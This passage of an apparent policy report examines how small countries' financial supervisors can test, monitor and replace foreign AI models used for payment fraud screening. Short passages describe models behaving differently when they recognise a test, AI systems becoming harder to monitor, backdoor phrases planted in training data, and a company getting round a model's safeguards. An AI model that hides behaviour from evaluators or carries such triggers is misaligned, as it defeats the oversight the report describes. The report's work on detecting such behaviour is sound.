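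Findings about the whole company are the most useful to other countries. For example, British examiners might discover that a developer releases new versions without proper checks, which would put customers everywhere at risk. But a successful recovery test at a data centre near London would not show how quickly the service would return in a country that uses a different data centre, or how long the invented country's vendors need to switch models.

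The supervisor can also ask the provider for information it has already given to other authorities. The Bank of England does this, and it accepts an incident report written for another authority if the report contains what British rules require. A small country could have its banks add a contract term requiring the developer to send their supervisor any incident report it sends to the EU or Britain, with other customers' details removed. This would take the developer little extra work. The supervisor would still have to check that the report covers the model version its vendors use.

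## Testing a model without access to its inside

A supervisor can learn how often a foreign developer's model misses fraud without visiting the developer. Banks can send the model old payments they know to be fraudulent or legitimate and count its mistakes. This method, called black-box testing, evaluates a model only by its outputs for chosen inputs.

### What each level of access can show

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box access is the least an auditor should accept because it yields evidence about the system itself. A supervisor that sees only a model's answers can measure how often it clears fraudulent transactions and can compare versions or vendors. The supervisor usually can't find out why the model made a mistake, or whether an unusual, untested input would make it fail.

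Black-box tests can prove that a model has a fault but cannot prove that it has none. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. An auditor who can examine a model's internal workings can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, and can train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Documents about the training data and the developer's own tests help an auditor decide where to look.

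Some APIs return probabilities along with the answer. A model that clears one payment with a probability of 99% and another with 51% gives the same answer for both, but a small update could reverse the second. A supervisor that records the probabilities may therefore notice a shift before any answer changes. Few APIs allow this, however. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and each endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

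A supervisor should be able to tell from version records which model gave an answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine used dated or numbered version names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

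Seven of the nine developers published figures from their own safety tests, which can show whether a developer knew about a weakness. But none of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the published tests. Such a check is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the model changes the code. A supervisor could ask other providers to do the same.

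A supervisor that had a model's weights could run it on its own computers, test it on real payment records without sending them abroad, and be sure that nobody had altered it between tests. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but developers of closed models are very unlikely to hand over the weights.

| Question about a payment service | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model miss more fraud than it did last month? | Answers |
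| Has the model changed since yesterday? | Answers, though probabilities make the check cheaper and more sensitive |
| Is this the version the bank approved? | Version records and a way to verify them |
| Did the developer know about a weakness? | The developer's own test results |
| Does a secret phrase make the model clear any payment? | Weights, and even these may not settle it |

### Building the test

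The supervisor should first decide which errors do harm. In the invented country, a missed fraud costs a customer money, and a genuine payment held by mistake may leave somebody without wages. Held payments also take up reviewers' time. If an update made the foreign model clear 93% of its payments instead of 95%, the reviewers would have 11,200 payments a day to check, and they can handle only 10,000. The backlog would do harm even if the model caught every fraud. The test therefore needs genuine payments as well as frauds. A late or unreadable answer should also count as an error.

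Next, the supervisor needs a private set of cases with known outcomes. It can collect frauds that the banks have confirmed, remove names and account numbers, and keep the fraudsters' local wording. Genuine payments are harder to label because some victims never report a fraud or take months to notice it, so labels on older payments are more reliable. The set should cover every common type of fraud, including payments disguised as rent. The developer may log whatever it receives, so the supervisor should hold back some cases until it needs to check a suspicious result. The invented developer charges one US cent per payment, so sending 2,000 frauds costs $20, and nearly all the expense is in collecting and labelling them.

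The supervisor then holds constant everything that could affect the answers, starting with the exact version of the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same general name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The test should also use the same host as the bank. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's cloud applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks.

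A model's behaviour can change even under a fixed version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measured tendency in such a model halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The study recommends recording the date and the answers to some standard questions along with the model's name.

An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same question, partly because a provider's servers process requests in changing groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of early ChatGPT models in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. At those rates, between 56 and 140 of 2,000 answers would differ on a second run. The supervisor should run the whole set several times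 at the start and record how much the results vary, as a baseline for later tests.

The banks or vendors then repeat the test regularly, perhaps monthly, and whenever they receive notice of a change. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and a set of new ones, and measuring the share of cases whose outcome changed. Some of those changes will be improvements, but staff can use the results to identify which payments to examine. Abraham and Bucknall would also require developers to disclose changes to filters, standing instructions and the routing of requests, because any of these can alter the answers even if the model stays the same.

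Testers should run the same cases through the vendor's finished product as well as directly through the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. A person could delete them in seconds, but software that tried to run the code would fail. A fraud-screening product could fail in the same way if the vendor's software expected the single word "hold" and the model began to answer in sentences.

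Before testing, the supervisor should check the developer's terms. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language that could cover benchmarking. A bank that tests its own fraud checks is not building a rival model, but written permission would remove any doubt about whether the terms allow the test.

### Telling a real change from chance

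Suppose the invented country's model missed 80 of 2,000 frauds (4%) in the first test and 120 of 2,000 (6%) after an update. If each test used a different random sample of frauds, part of the difference could be luck. The average miss rate is 5%, so the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)), or about 0.69 percentage points. The actual difference of 2 points is 2.9 times the standard error, a ratio statisticians call z. Chance alone would produce a z at least this large, in either direction, only about 0.4% of the time, so the model has almost certainly become worse.

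With 200 frauds in each test, the same miss rates of 4% and 6% would mean 8 misses and then 12. The standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points and z about 0.9. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time, so the supervisor could not tell whether the model had got worse. If the rise were real, the harm would be just as great as before. If 1% of the 160,000 payments the model screens each day are frauds, a rise from 4% to 6% lets through 32 more a day.

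This calculation assumes that the cases for each test are drawn separately. If the supervisor sends the same 2,000 frauds both times, a fraud that is hard to recognise is hard in both tests, and the formula usually overstates the role of chance. The supervisor should instead use a paired statistical test, such as McNemar's, which counts only the frauds whose outcome changed.

Suppose the new version still misses 70 of the 80 frauds that the old one missed. It now catches the other 10 but misses 50 that the old version caught. If the update had made no difference overall, these 60 changes would split about evenly, like coin tosses. The z value is (50 − 10)/√(50 + 10), or about 5.2, so the same totals give much stronger evidence than before.

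Pairing cannot make up for a test set that is too small. If misses rise from 8 to 12 in a set of 200 frauds, the clearest possible result is four new misses and no new catches. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

Testing too often causes false alarms. A test at the 5% level, which corresponds to a z of about 2, raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A supervisor that tests every week can expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year, and has about a 7% chance of a year without one. Staff who keep finding nothing will soon stop investigating alarms. When a test raises an alarm, the supervisor can repeat it on the cases it held back and contact the developer only if the second test raises one too. If the two tests are independent, that leaves 52 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.13 false alarms a year, or about one every eight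 years.

### Detecting silent changes

Testing the model on 2,000 frauds every hour would be wasteful, but the supervisor can use a much cheaper check to detect changes and decide when to run the full test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a check that sends a model the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities of possible first words in its reply from one day to the next. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

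Researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the study. A bank that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may therefore face more unannounced changes than one that buys a dated version from a large developer.

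*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for short prompts to which the model gives one of two first words about equally often. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes it choose the same one almost every time. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method scored an AUC of 0.9, meaning that, given one changed and one unchanged model, it rates the changed one as more suspicious 90% of the time. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that uses only answers cost $67 a year and scored 0.88.

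The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One host's records confirm that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The endpoints sampled were inexpensive, so a supervisor should not expect the same rate of changes from a leading developer's dated versions.

Some faults affect only part of a service. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault affected 16% of the invented country's payments, the model would have to miss 16.5% of the frauds among those payments for the overall miss rate to rise from 4% to 6%. Even a test with 2,000 frauds could fail to detect a milder fault.

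A vendor or hosting company could also save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that scores each answer by how surprising it would be if it came from the promised model. After allowing for the host's settings, the test counts the answers that still look out of place. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69%. The auditor also needs the promised model's weights, so the test works only for open-weight models.

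For a closed model, *KBF* (2026) compares the suspect service with the developer's own API. In simulations, it detected substitution 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to another model. A pass does not prove authenticity, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers, acknowledges. A supervisor who doubts a fraud-screening vendor could also ask for the developer's invoices, which would show roughly how many requests the vendor had paid for.

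### Why a good result can mislead

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If the model makes no errors of a certain kind in 2,000 randomly chosen payments, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. At 160,000 payments a day, that would mean up to about 240 errors a day. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the supervisor would need about 300,000 payments with no such errors. Random cases are also almost useless for finding a phrase that an attacker has planted in the training data, because they are unlikely to contain it.

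A test set can leak, for instance if a vendor uses the cases to improve its product. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 frauds leak and the new version catches them all, but still misses 4% of the other 1,500, or 60 frauds. Its measured miss rate falls from 4% to 3%, although it is no better at catching new frauds. A much worse result on cases the supervisor held back would reveal the leak.

Fraudsters also change their methods. A model may still miss 4% of the cases in a fixed, older test set while it clears nearly all of this month's disguised rent payments, so the supervisor has to keep adding recent cases in a separate set. The model or product has probably changed if results get worse on the fixed set, and the fraud has probably changed if they get worse only on the recent one. The bank can check by running the old version of the model on the recent cases, if the developer has not yet retired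 it.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found signs in its pre-release tests that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

In 43% of the behavioural test transcripts for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32%. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the behaviour changed or by how much. Without that information, a supervisor cannot correct the test results for the effect.

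The danger that a model will behave differently when tested is probably smaller for fraud checks than for agents, because a single payment contains few clues that it is a test. The supervisor can remove most of those clues by sending test payments through the vendor's normal channel, mixed with real ones and with realistic dates and amounts. It can also resubmit frauds that the model missed in live use. If the same version of the model now catches far more of them than its usual variation would explain, it may be treating tests differently from real payments.

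### Sharing the work

AISI has the most relevant technical experience in Britain, but it mainly tests for other dangers. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. A financial supervisor could still use AISI's methods and its free testing software, Inspect, but would have to supply the fraud cases itself. AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June, and a smaller country could seek similar cooperation.

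The FCA already tests some financial software from the outside. As A-Team Insight describes, it uses artificial data to check whether firms' screening systems recognise names on the British sanctions list, including inexact matches. The regulator is extending this work to frauds in which criminals trick people into sending them money. A small supervisor could copy this approach without help from a model developer.

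The FCA also helps firms try out AI before they use it widely. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still experimenting, while AI Live Testing is for those ready to use a system with real customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first live-testing group, which started in late 2025. A second group began testing in April 2026, and its projects include payments by AI agents and detecting money laundering, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026).

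Live testing has no published error rates yet. The FCA plans to release an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Live testing may also reveal more about how banks use models than about the models themselves. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that respondents to the FCA's consultation on live testing raised concerns about the transparency of third-party models.

A supervisor could use simulated payments to test a foreign foundation model without sending customers' records abroad. In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England used simulated payments to study whether analysis across a whole payment system could expose accounts used for financial crime. This analysis helped banks find 12% more of these accounts, and 26% more when the criminals' methods were new. The project did not test a foreign foundation model.

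Several countries could also work together to watch for unannounced changes to models. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes "observatories" that would collect models' answers over time and make them available to everyone who depends on the same models. Supervisors could warn each other of a change without revealing anything about their banks. Pooling fraud cases would give each country a larger test set, but it would be riskier because the cases would be more likely to leak.

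## Preparing for a foreign model to be withdrawn

A foreign model can be withdrawn overnight, even if it has passed every test. In June 2026, after an order from the US government, two American models were unavailable for more than two weeks.

### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On Thursday evening, Amazon told US officials that it had found a way around the safeguards, and at least five other companies called the administration. By Friday night, Anthropic had switched off both models.

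Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An unnamed Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An official says the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 pm. Even a customer who learned of the letter as soon as it arrived would have had less than five hours to prepare.

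Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States, and threatened penalties for non-compliance. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters about particular buyers, such as chip buyers in China. This one covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented. American customers also lost access to the models, because Anthropic could not block only foreigners.

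Buying access through a cloud company did not protect customers. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its most capable model on general sale until that week.

American customers regained access first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised access through AWS, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", so a bank that used one of those clouds may have waited longer than the 18 days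 the controls lasted.

The service also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks harmless programming requests more often than before and sends every request it blocks to Opus 4.8. A bank that had validated Fable 5 on 11 June would have needed to test it again in July, because some answers could now come from another model.

Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic argues that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models, which the government left alone, could do the same things. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. A foreign supervisor doesn't need to decide who is right, since it would have had no say in the order anyway. The head of the American export control agency told a House committee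 that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Another model could be withdrawn. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The next dispute may do less harm, however, because Anthropic has agreed to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing. Foreign banks lose an upgrade if officials object before a model goes on sale, but they may lose something they already depend on if officials object afterwards.

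### The effect on financial firms

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which limits what the case can show about finance. A bank that needs 56 days to validate a new model would have barely started. No public evidence shows that the order stopped any bank's payments or fraud checks. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning of far-reaching consequences for European and British banks, but the warning is about what could happen.

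Banks had more reason to care about Mythos, which helps them find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. Five large American banks, including JPMorgan and Citi, had indicated by early June that they had access to a Mythos model, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026). An ECB official said in Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) that banks in the euro area had no access in mid-May. Unless that changed in the following month, they had no access to lose on 12 June, but were already at a disadvantage without it.

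JPMorgan removed Anthropic's models from the list available to its Hong Kong staff that month, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The State of AI's *First Goldman, Now JPMorgan Blocks Claude for Its Hong Kong Staff* (2026). The report appeared six days after the order, but the order probably wasn't the reason. Goldman Sachs had already taken the same step, American developers had their own limits on use in Hong Kong, and no published source links JPMorgan's decision to the order.

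The June case is good evidence of how quickly a model can be withdrawn, but not of how much damage a withdrawal does. If the order had covered a model that banks had used for a year, the effects could have been far worse.

### Earlier cut-offs

Foreign law has already cut companies off from technology they relied on. In April 2022 the US government imposed sanctions on Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank, and technology suppliers including Microsoft stopped serving it. A Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April, 16 days after the sanctions, although by most accounts it was still financially sound. The loss of technology was not the only cause, since other banks and business partners had also stopped dealing with it. But a bank can hardly operate, or even wind down in an orderly way, without access to its email and records.

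The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off the refiner's email and other services within days. Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on Nayara. The company went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. Few Indian companies would have planned for an American supplier applying European law to them.

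The sanctions in these two cases targeted particular customers, while the order of June 2026 targeted a product. A bank can prepare for the loss of one product by keeping another American model ready. Sanctions on the bank itself would probably take away every American model at once, along with the cloud it runs on. Most banks face little risk of that, but one with a large shareholder in a sanctioned country should choose a fallback that no foreign company can switch off.

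### Eighteen days without the model

If a similar order removed the foreign model in the invented country, the two larger vendors could no longer screen 160,000 flagged payments a day, and human reviewers could check only 10,000 of them. The banks would have to delay or refuse the other 150,000, or release them unchecked. Over 18 days, that comes to 2.7 million payments.

If 1% of the flagged payments are frauds and the model normally misses 4% of those, about 64 frauds get past it each day. If the banks release 150,000 payments a day unchecked, about 1,500 frauds go through each day, or 27,000 over 18 days. The true number would probably be higher, because criminals would soon notice that the checks were off. Refusing the payments would stop those frauds but also turn away 148,500 genuine payments a day, or 99 for every fraud.

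Delaying payments is reasonable for an outage of a few hours, but a longer delay also leaves the reviewers with a backlog once the model returns. The model can work through one day's 150,000 delayed payments quickly, but it usually refers 5% of them, or 7,500, to the reviewers. They can normally review an extra 2,000 a day, so they would need almost four days to catch up. After an 18-day outage, the model would refer 135,000 payments, and the reviewers would need more than two months.

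The law may also rule out some of these choices. Banks in the euro area must complete an instant payment within ten seconds, so they would have to refuse a payment they could not check in time. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but a flag from a simple rule may not count as reasonable grounds. A supervisor should find out what its law permits and draft any emergency exemption it might need in advance.

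A mixture of the three choices works better than any one of them. Suppose 90,000 of the 160,000 payments are for less than $100. The banks release these. If 1% are fraudulent, customers lose at most 900 × $100 = $90,000 a day. The reviewers check the 10,000 largest payments. The banks hold the other 60,000 for a day, ask the senders to confirm them, and release the ones they confirm. Some of these will still be fraudulent, because a criminal may have persuaded the sender that the payment is genuine. But no backlog builds up, so the country could keep this going for 18 days.

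### Writing the exit plan

An exit plan is a firm's tested plan for continuing a service after it loses a supplier. DORA requires one for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. Many plans assume an orderly move over several months, with help from the departing supplier. A plan for a foreign model also has to work if the model is withdrawn without notice, outside business hours, and the supplier gives no help.

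The bank starts by ranking its services by how long each can be down before the outage causes serious harm. Fraud checks on instant payments may be able to stop for only minutes, customer service for a day, and a tool that helps programmers for several weeks. The bank ranks services instead of models because the same model may support all three. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every piece of software that called the two models and then disable or reroute it. A bank that has already mapped its use of models can do this in an hour, while others would have to search for the software during the outage.

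Next, the bank chooses a fallback for each service near the top of the list and decides how good it has to be. For the invented country's fraud checks, one limit is the number of payments the reviewers can handle, which is 10,000 a day. The fallback would screen 160,000 payments a day, so it may refer no more than 6.25% of them. A model that caught slightly more fraud but referred 8% would leave 2,800 payments a day waiting for review.

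The bank should validate the fallback model in advance. If validation began on the day the main model was withdrawn and took 56 days, 8.4 million payments would go without a proper check in that time. Validation also goes out of date, so the vendor should run the supervisor's private fraud cases on both models whenever either changes.

A fallback also needs enough capacity. When a popular model is withdrawn, its other customers look for a replacement at the same time, and a developer may limit how many requests a new customer can send. This could be a problem even though 160,000 payments a day average fewer than two a second, which is little for a large developer. The vendors can reserve capacity by contract and send the fallback a share of real payments every day. Sending it 5% of the payments, or 8,000 a day, would cost about $29,000 a year at one US cent each. The vendors would then also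 find out straight away if the fallback stopped working or their access lapsed.

Moving to another model is much easier if the vendor keeps everything it needs in a form that any model can use. This includes the written instructions, labelled fraud cases, records of past decisions and examples used for any fine-tuning. The vendor cannot keep a fine-tuned version of a closed model when it switches, but it can train another model on the same examples. Instructions that work with one model may work badly with the next, so the vendor should keep a tested set for each. The bank should hold its own copies in case it loses the vendor and the model together.

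Finally, the banks and vendors rehearse the switch, preferably without warning and outside office hours. They measure how long it takes and how many frauds the fallback misses, and they check whether anyone on duty has the authority to order the switch. They should also practise switching back, because the original model may return with different filters.

The supervisor should make the vendors rehearse together, because each could pass its own rehearsal and the reviewers could still fall behind when all the vendors lose the model at once. Suppose the fallback refers 7% of payments. If only the largest vendor switches, its 90,000 daily payments produce 6,300 referrals. The second vendor still uses the main model, which refers 3,500 of its 70,000 payments, so the reviewers receive 9,800 referrals and can keep up. If both vendors switch, the reviewers receive 11,200, which is 1,200 a day more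 than they can handle.

### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Capability | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Somewhat lower | Lowest, with the same contract and API | The same company and government |
| Second foreign developer | Similar | A second contract, regular tests and some live traffic | Often the same government |
| Open-weight model run locally | Some months behind the best | Machines and engineers | Foreign chips and future versions |
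| Domestic model | Usually lower on general tasks, possibly equal on narrow ones | Very high for a large model, modest for a small one | Foreign chips and often a foreign cloud |
| Simple rules with staff | 10,000 payments a day in the invented example | Wages and training | No foreign model |

An older model from the same developer is a sensible first fallback, because officials are usually more concerned about new models than old ones. It would have been enough in June, when customers who had used Fable 5 for three days could go back to Opus 4.8, often by changing a single setting. However, an older model is no help if a government restricts the whole company or the developer fails, and the developer may retire it.

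A second developer covers those cases. The June order did not apply to OpenAI's models, even though Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses in software. But the American government could restrict several American developers at once. A French or Korean developer would reduce that risk, provided its model does not run in an American cloud.

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines no longer depends on any company's continuing permission. Such models were often too weak for the work, but that is now much less of a problem. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Chinese companies release open-weight models that rival Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is the model that Anthropic's customers fell back on. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that a Chinese model had matched a leading American one on important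 cyber security tests. Neither comparison measures fraud detection, so a bank still has to test the models on its own cases.

A standby need not be prohibitively expensive either. Suppose the invented country's vendors share two servers that cost $800,000 and last four years, and pay $300,000 a year for engineers and electricity. The total is $500,000 a year, in addition to the $584,000 they pay the foreign developer. Spread over all 3.65 billion instant payments a year, the standby would cost one cent for every 73 payments.

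A Chinese model may contain a weakness that somebody planted during training, even if the bank runs it on its own computers, and no test can rule that out. American regulators also ask banks whether they use Chinese-built technology. A bank with a large business in the United States may therefore prefer an American or French open-weight model, even a slightly weaker one. An export order cannot disable a copy the bank has already downloaded. A bank that chooses a Chinese model can limit the danger by using ordinary software to hold every payment above a set amount, whatever the model answers.

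Simple rules combined with manual review by staff are the only fallback on the list that works when every large model is unavailable, so every exit plan for a payment system should end with them. But the country's present reviewers can check only 10,000 of the 160,000 payments by hand, and checking them all would take 16 times as many reviewers. The banks could train other staff to help for a few days, which might double the number checked but would still leave most payments unchecked.

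### The case for national or European models

European authorities were already worried about their dependence on foreign AI when the June order came. On 25 June, while both models were still unavailable in Europe, the European Systemic Risk Board described the concentration of leading AI developers outside the EU as a source of "strategic dependency and geopolitical risk" in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, wants measures to secure access to new models for all member states. It warns that access for only some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

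*Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* (Roux, 2026) reports that the Board also wants the EU to build its own capacity and "strategic autonomy" in this area. The warning does not mention the June order. The Board is mainly concerned that European banks may lack the best tools to defend themselves against attackers, which is a different problem from keeping payments running during an outage.

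The argument for a domestic model is strongest where a foreign government might cut off supply for years. No foreign official can order a domestic developer to stop supplying its model, and building one gives the country engineers whom its financial supervisor might later hire.

Russia's card payments show that a domestic substitute can work. After American sanctions made Visa and Mastercard stop serving several Russian banks in 2014, Russia built its own system for processing domestic card payments. When both companies suspended their Russian business in March 2022, their Russian-issued cards kept working in shops in Russia, though not abroad. But a card network follows fixed rules that competent engineers can copy. A leading foundation model is far harder to build, and an adequate copy may be well behind a year later.

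The trade body techUK argues that control and choice matter more than ownership. In its view, a bank is safe if it can decide where a model runs, see what happens to its data and move to another supplier, whatever the developer's nationality. techUK's members include American technology companies that would lose business if governments insisted on domestic models, but the events of June largely support its argument. A customer with a second model ready, or with an open-weight model on its own machines, could have carried on without owning any part of an AI company. A customer that relied on a single model from a purely European developer would still have been unable to carry on if that model failed.

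Domestic ownership can also end with a sale. Featurespace, a company in Cambridge, England, developed models that detect payment fraud for banks. Visa bought it in December 2024, so British banks that had chosen a British supplier became customers of an American one. A government can block such a sale if it has the legal power and acts in time, but a model's domestic origin alone does not prevent one.

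techUK's argument is weaker over long periods. Having a choice of models helps little if all the good ones come from two countries and both restrict exports. A downloaded model keeps working, but a bank that can't get newer versions will slowly fall behind fraudsters, who may be using newer models. A large economy such as the EU therefore has good reason to support its own developers, even if their models are not the best.

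Some European models are already available to banks. HSBC agreed in December 2025 to run models from the French company Mistral on its own systems, and mentioned fraud checks as a possible later use. The announcement included no error rates. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, and its technical report shows results close to the best among models with fully published training data. Those results come from general language tests, which don't show whether Apertus can recognise a fraudulent payment disguised as rent.

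For fraud checks, banks could replace the foreign model with a domestic one that uses gradient boosting, which runs on ordinary computers, instead of a large language model. Such a model cannot interpret a payment description as well as a foundation model can, but it can use the amount, the time, the age of the recipient's account and the sender's past behaviour. It could also screen all 160,000 payments a day. If it met the 6.25% limit on referrals and missed, say, 8% of frauds instead of 4%, about 64 more frauds would get through each day than with the foreign model. That is far fewer than the 1,500 a day that would get through if the banks released payments unchecked.

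A country of five million people would therefore do better to build this kind of model first than to train a rival to Claude. Its banks could pool their records of confirmed fraud, as far as privacy law allows, and the payment system's operator could run the model for all of them. If the small model missed too many disguised payments in the supervisor's tests, the operator could add an open-weight model to read the descriptions, at roughly the $500,000 a year estimated above.

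## Supervisors that use foreign models themselves

Financial authorities use foundation models for their own work too. An authority that buys one from a foreign developer depends on a company it may have to oversee, and may let that company see confidential records. As a customer, it can also ask the developer questions it has no legal power to ask as a supervisor.

### What the authorities use models for

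Central banks mostly use generative AI to work through large amounts of text, as Araujo, Bruno and colleagues describe in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*. Germany's Bundesbank has built a tool that sorts documents into categories. Denmark's central bank analyses job advertisements to see which skills employers want, and Australia's uses generative AI to process written survey answers. Authorities are also interested in defending their own computers. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* gives practical advice on building cyber-defence "harnesses", the software that controls what a model can see and do.

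Few of these descriptions name the underlying model, but the National Bank of Romania's does. The bank used OpenAI's ChatGPT and a specialised financial model to build an index of the language in financial news. It therefore relied on an American company for part of an official analysis, but the articles were already published, so little confidential information could have leaked.

Supervisors' own files are highly sensitive. To answer questions about them, an authority can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the relevant passages in a collection of documents and sends them to the model along with the question. The answers are easier to check because staff can see which passages the model used. But if the model runs on someone else's computers, the authority sends those passages outside its own systems with every question, even if it keeps the collection on its own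 machines.

Most authorities are still at an early stage of adopting AI. Of the 130 regulators in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey, 40% were still exploring AI and only 2% were using it to transform their operations, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that about two in ten described their adoption as advanced, less than half the rate among financial firms. These are the authorities' own ratings. In a separate survey of central banks, more than 60% of respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations. Those that did use it mainly used it to summarise data or scan markets, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*.

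S&P Global warns that slow adoption could limit supervisors' ability to assess the models banks use. This is plausible, since people who use a model every day learn where it goes wrong. But many authorities lack more basic information. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that only 24% of those in the Cambridge survey collect data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. The Financial Stability Board found much wider data collection among its members, probably because they come mostly from large economies. A small supervisor that can fund only one project should ask its banks which models they use before it buys a model for itself.

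### Helping staff and shaping decisions

An examiner who asks a model to translate a letter can read the translation and correct it. A tool that selects which filings the examiner reads has much more influence, because nobody may ever look at the filings it leaves out.

Suppose the invented country's supervisor receives 400 filings a quarter and a model selects 40 for examination. The supervisor can truthfully claim that a person makes every decision, but people examine only the 40 filings the model selected. If 5% of the other 360 contain a serious fault, 18 faulty filings go unnoticed. Staff could also read 36 of those 360, chosen at random. They would then have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 18 and learning that the model misses serious faults.

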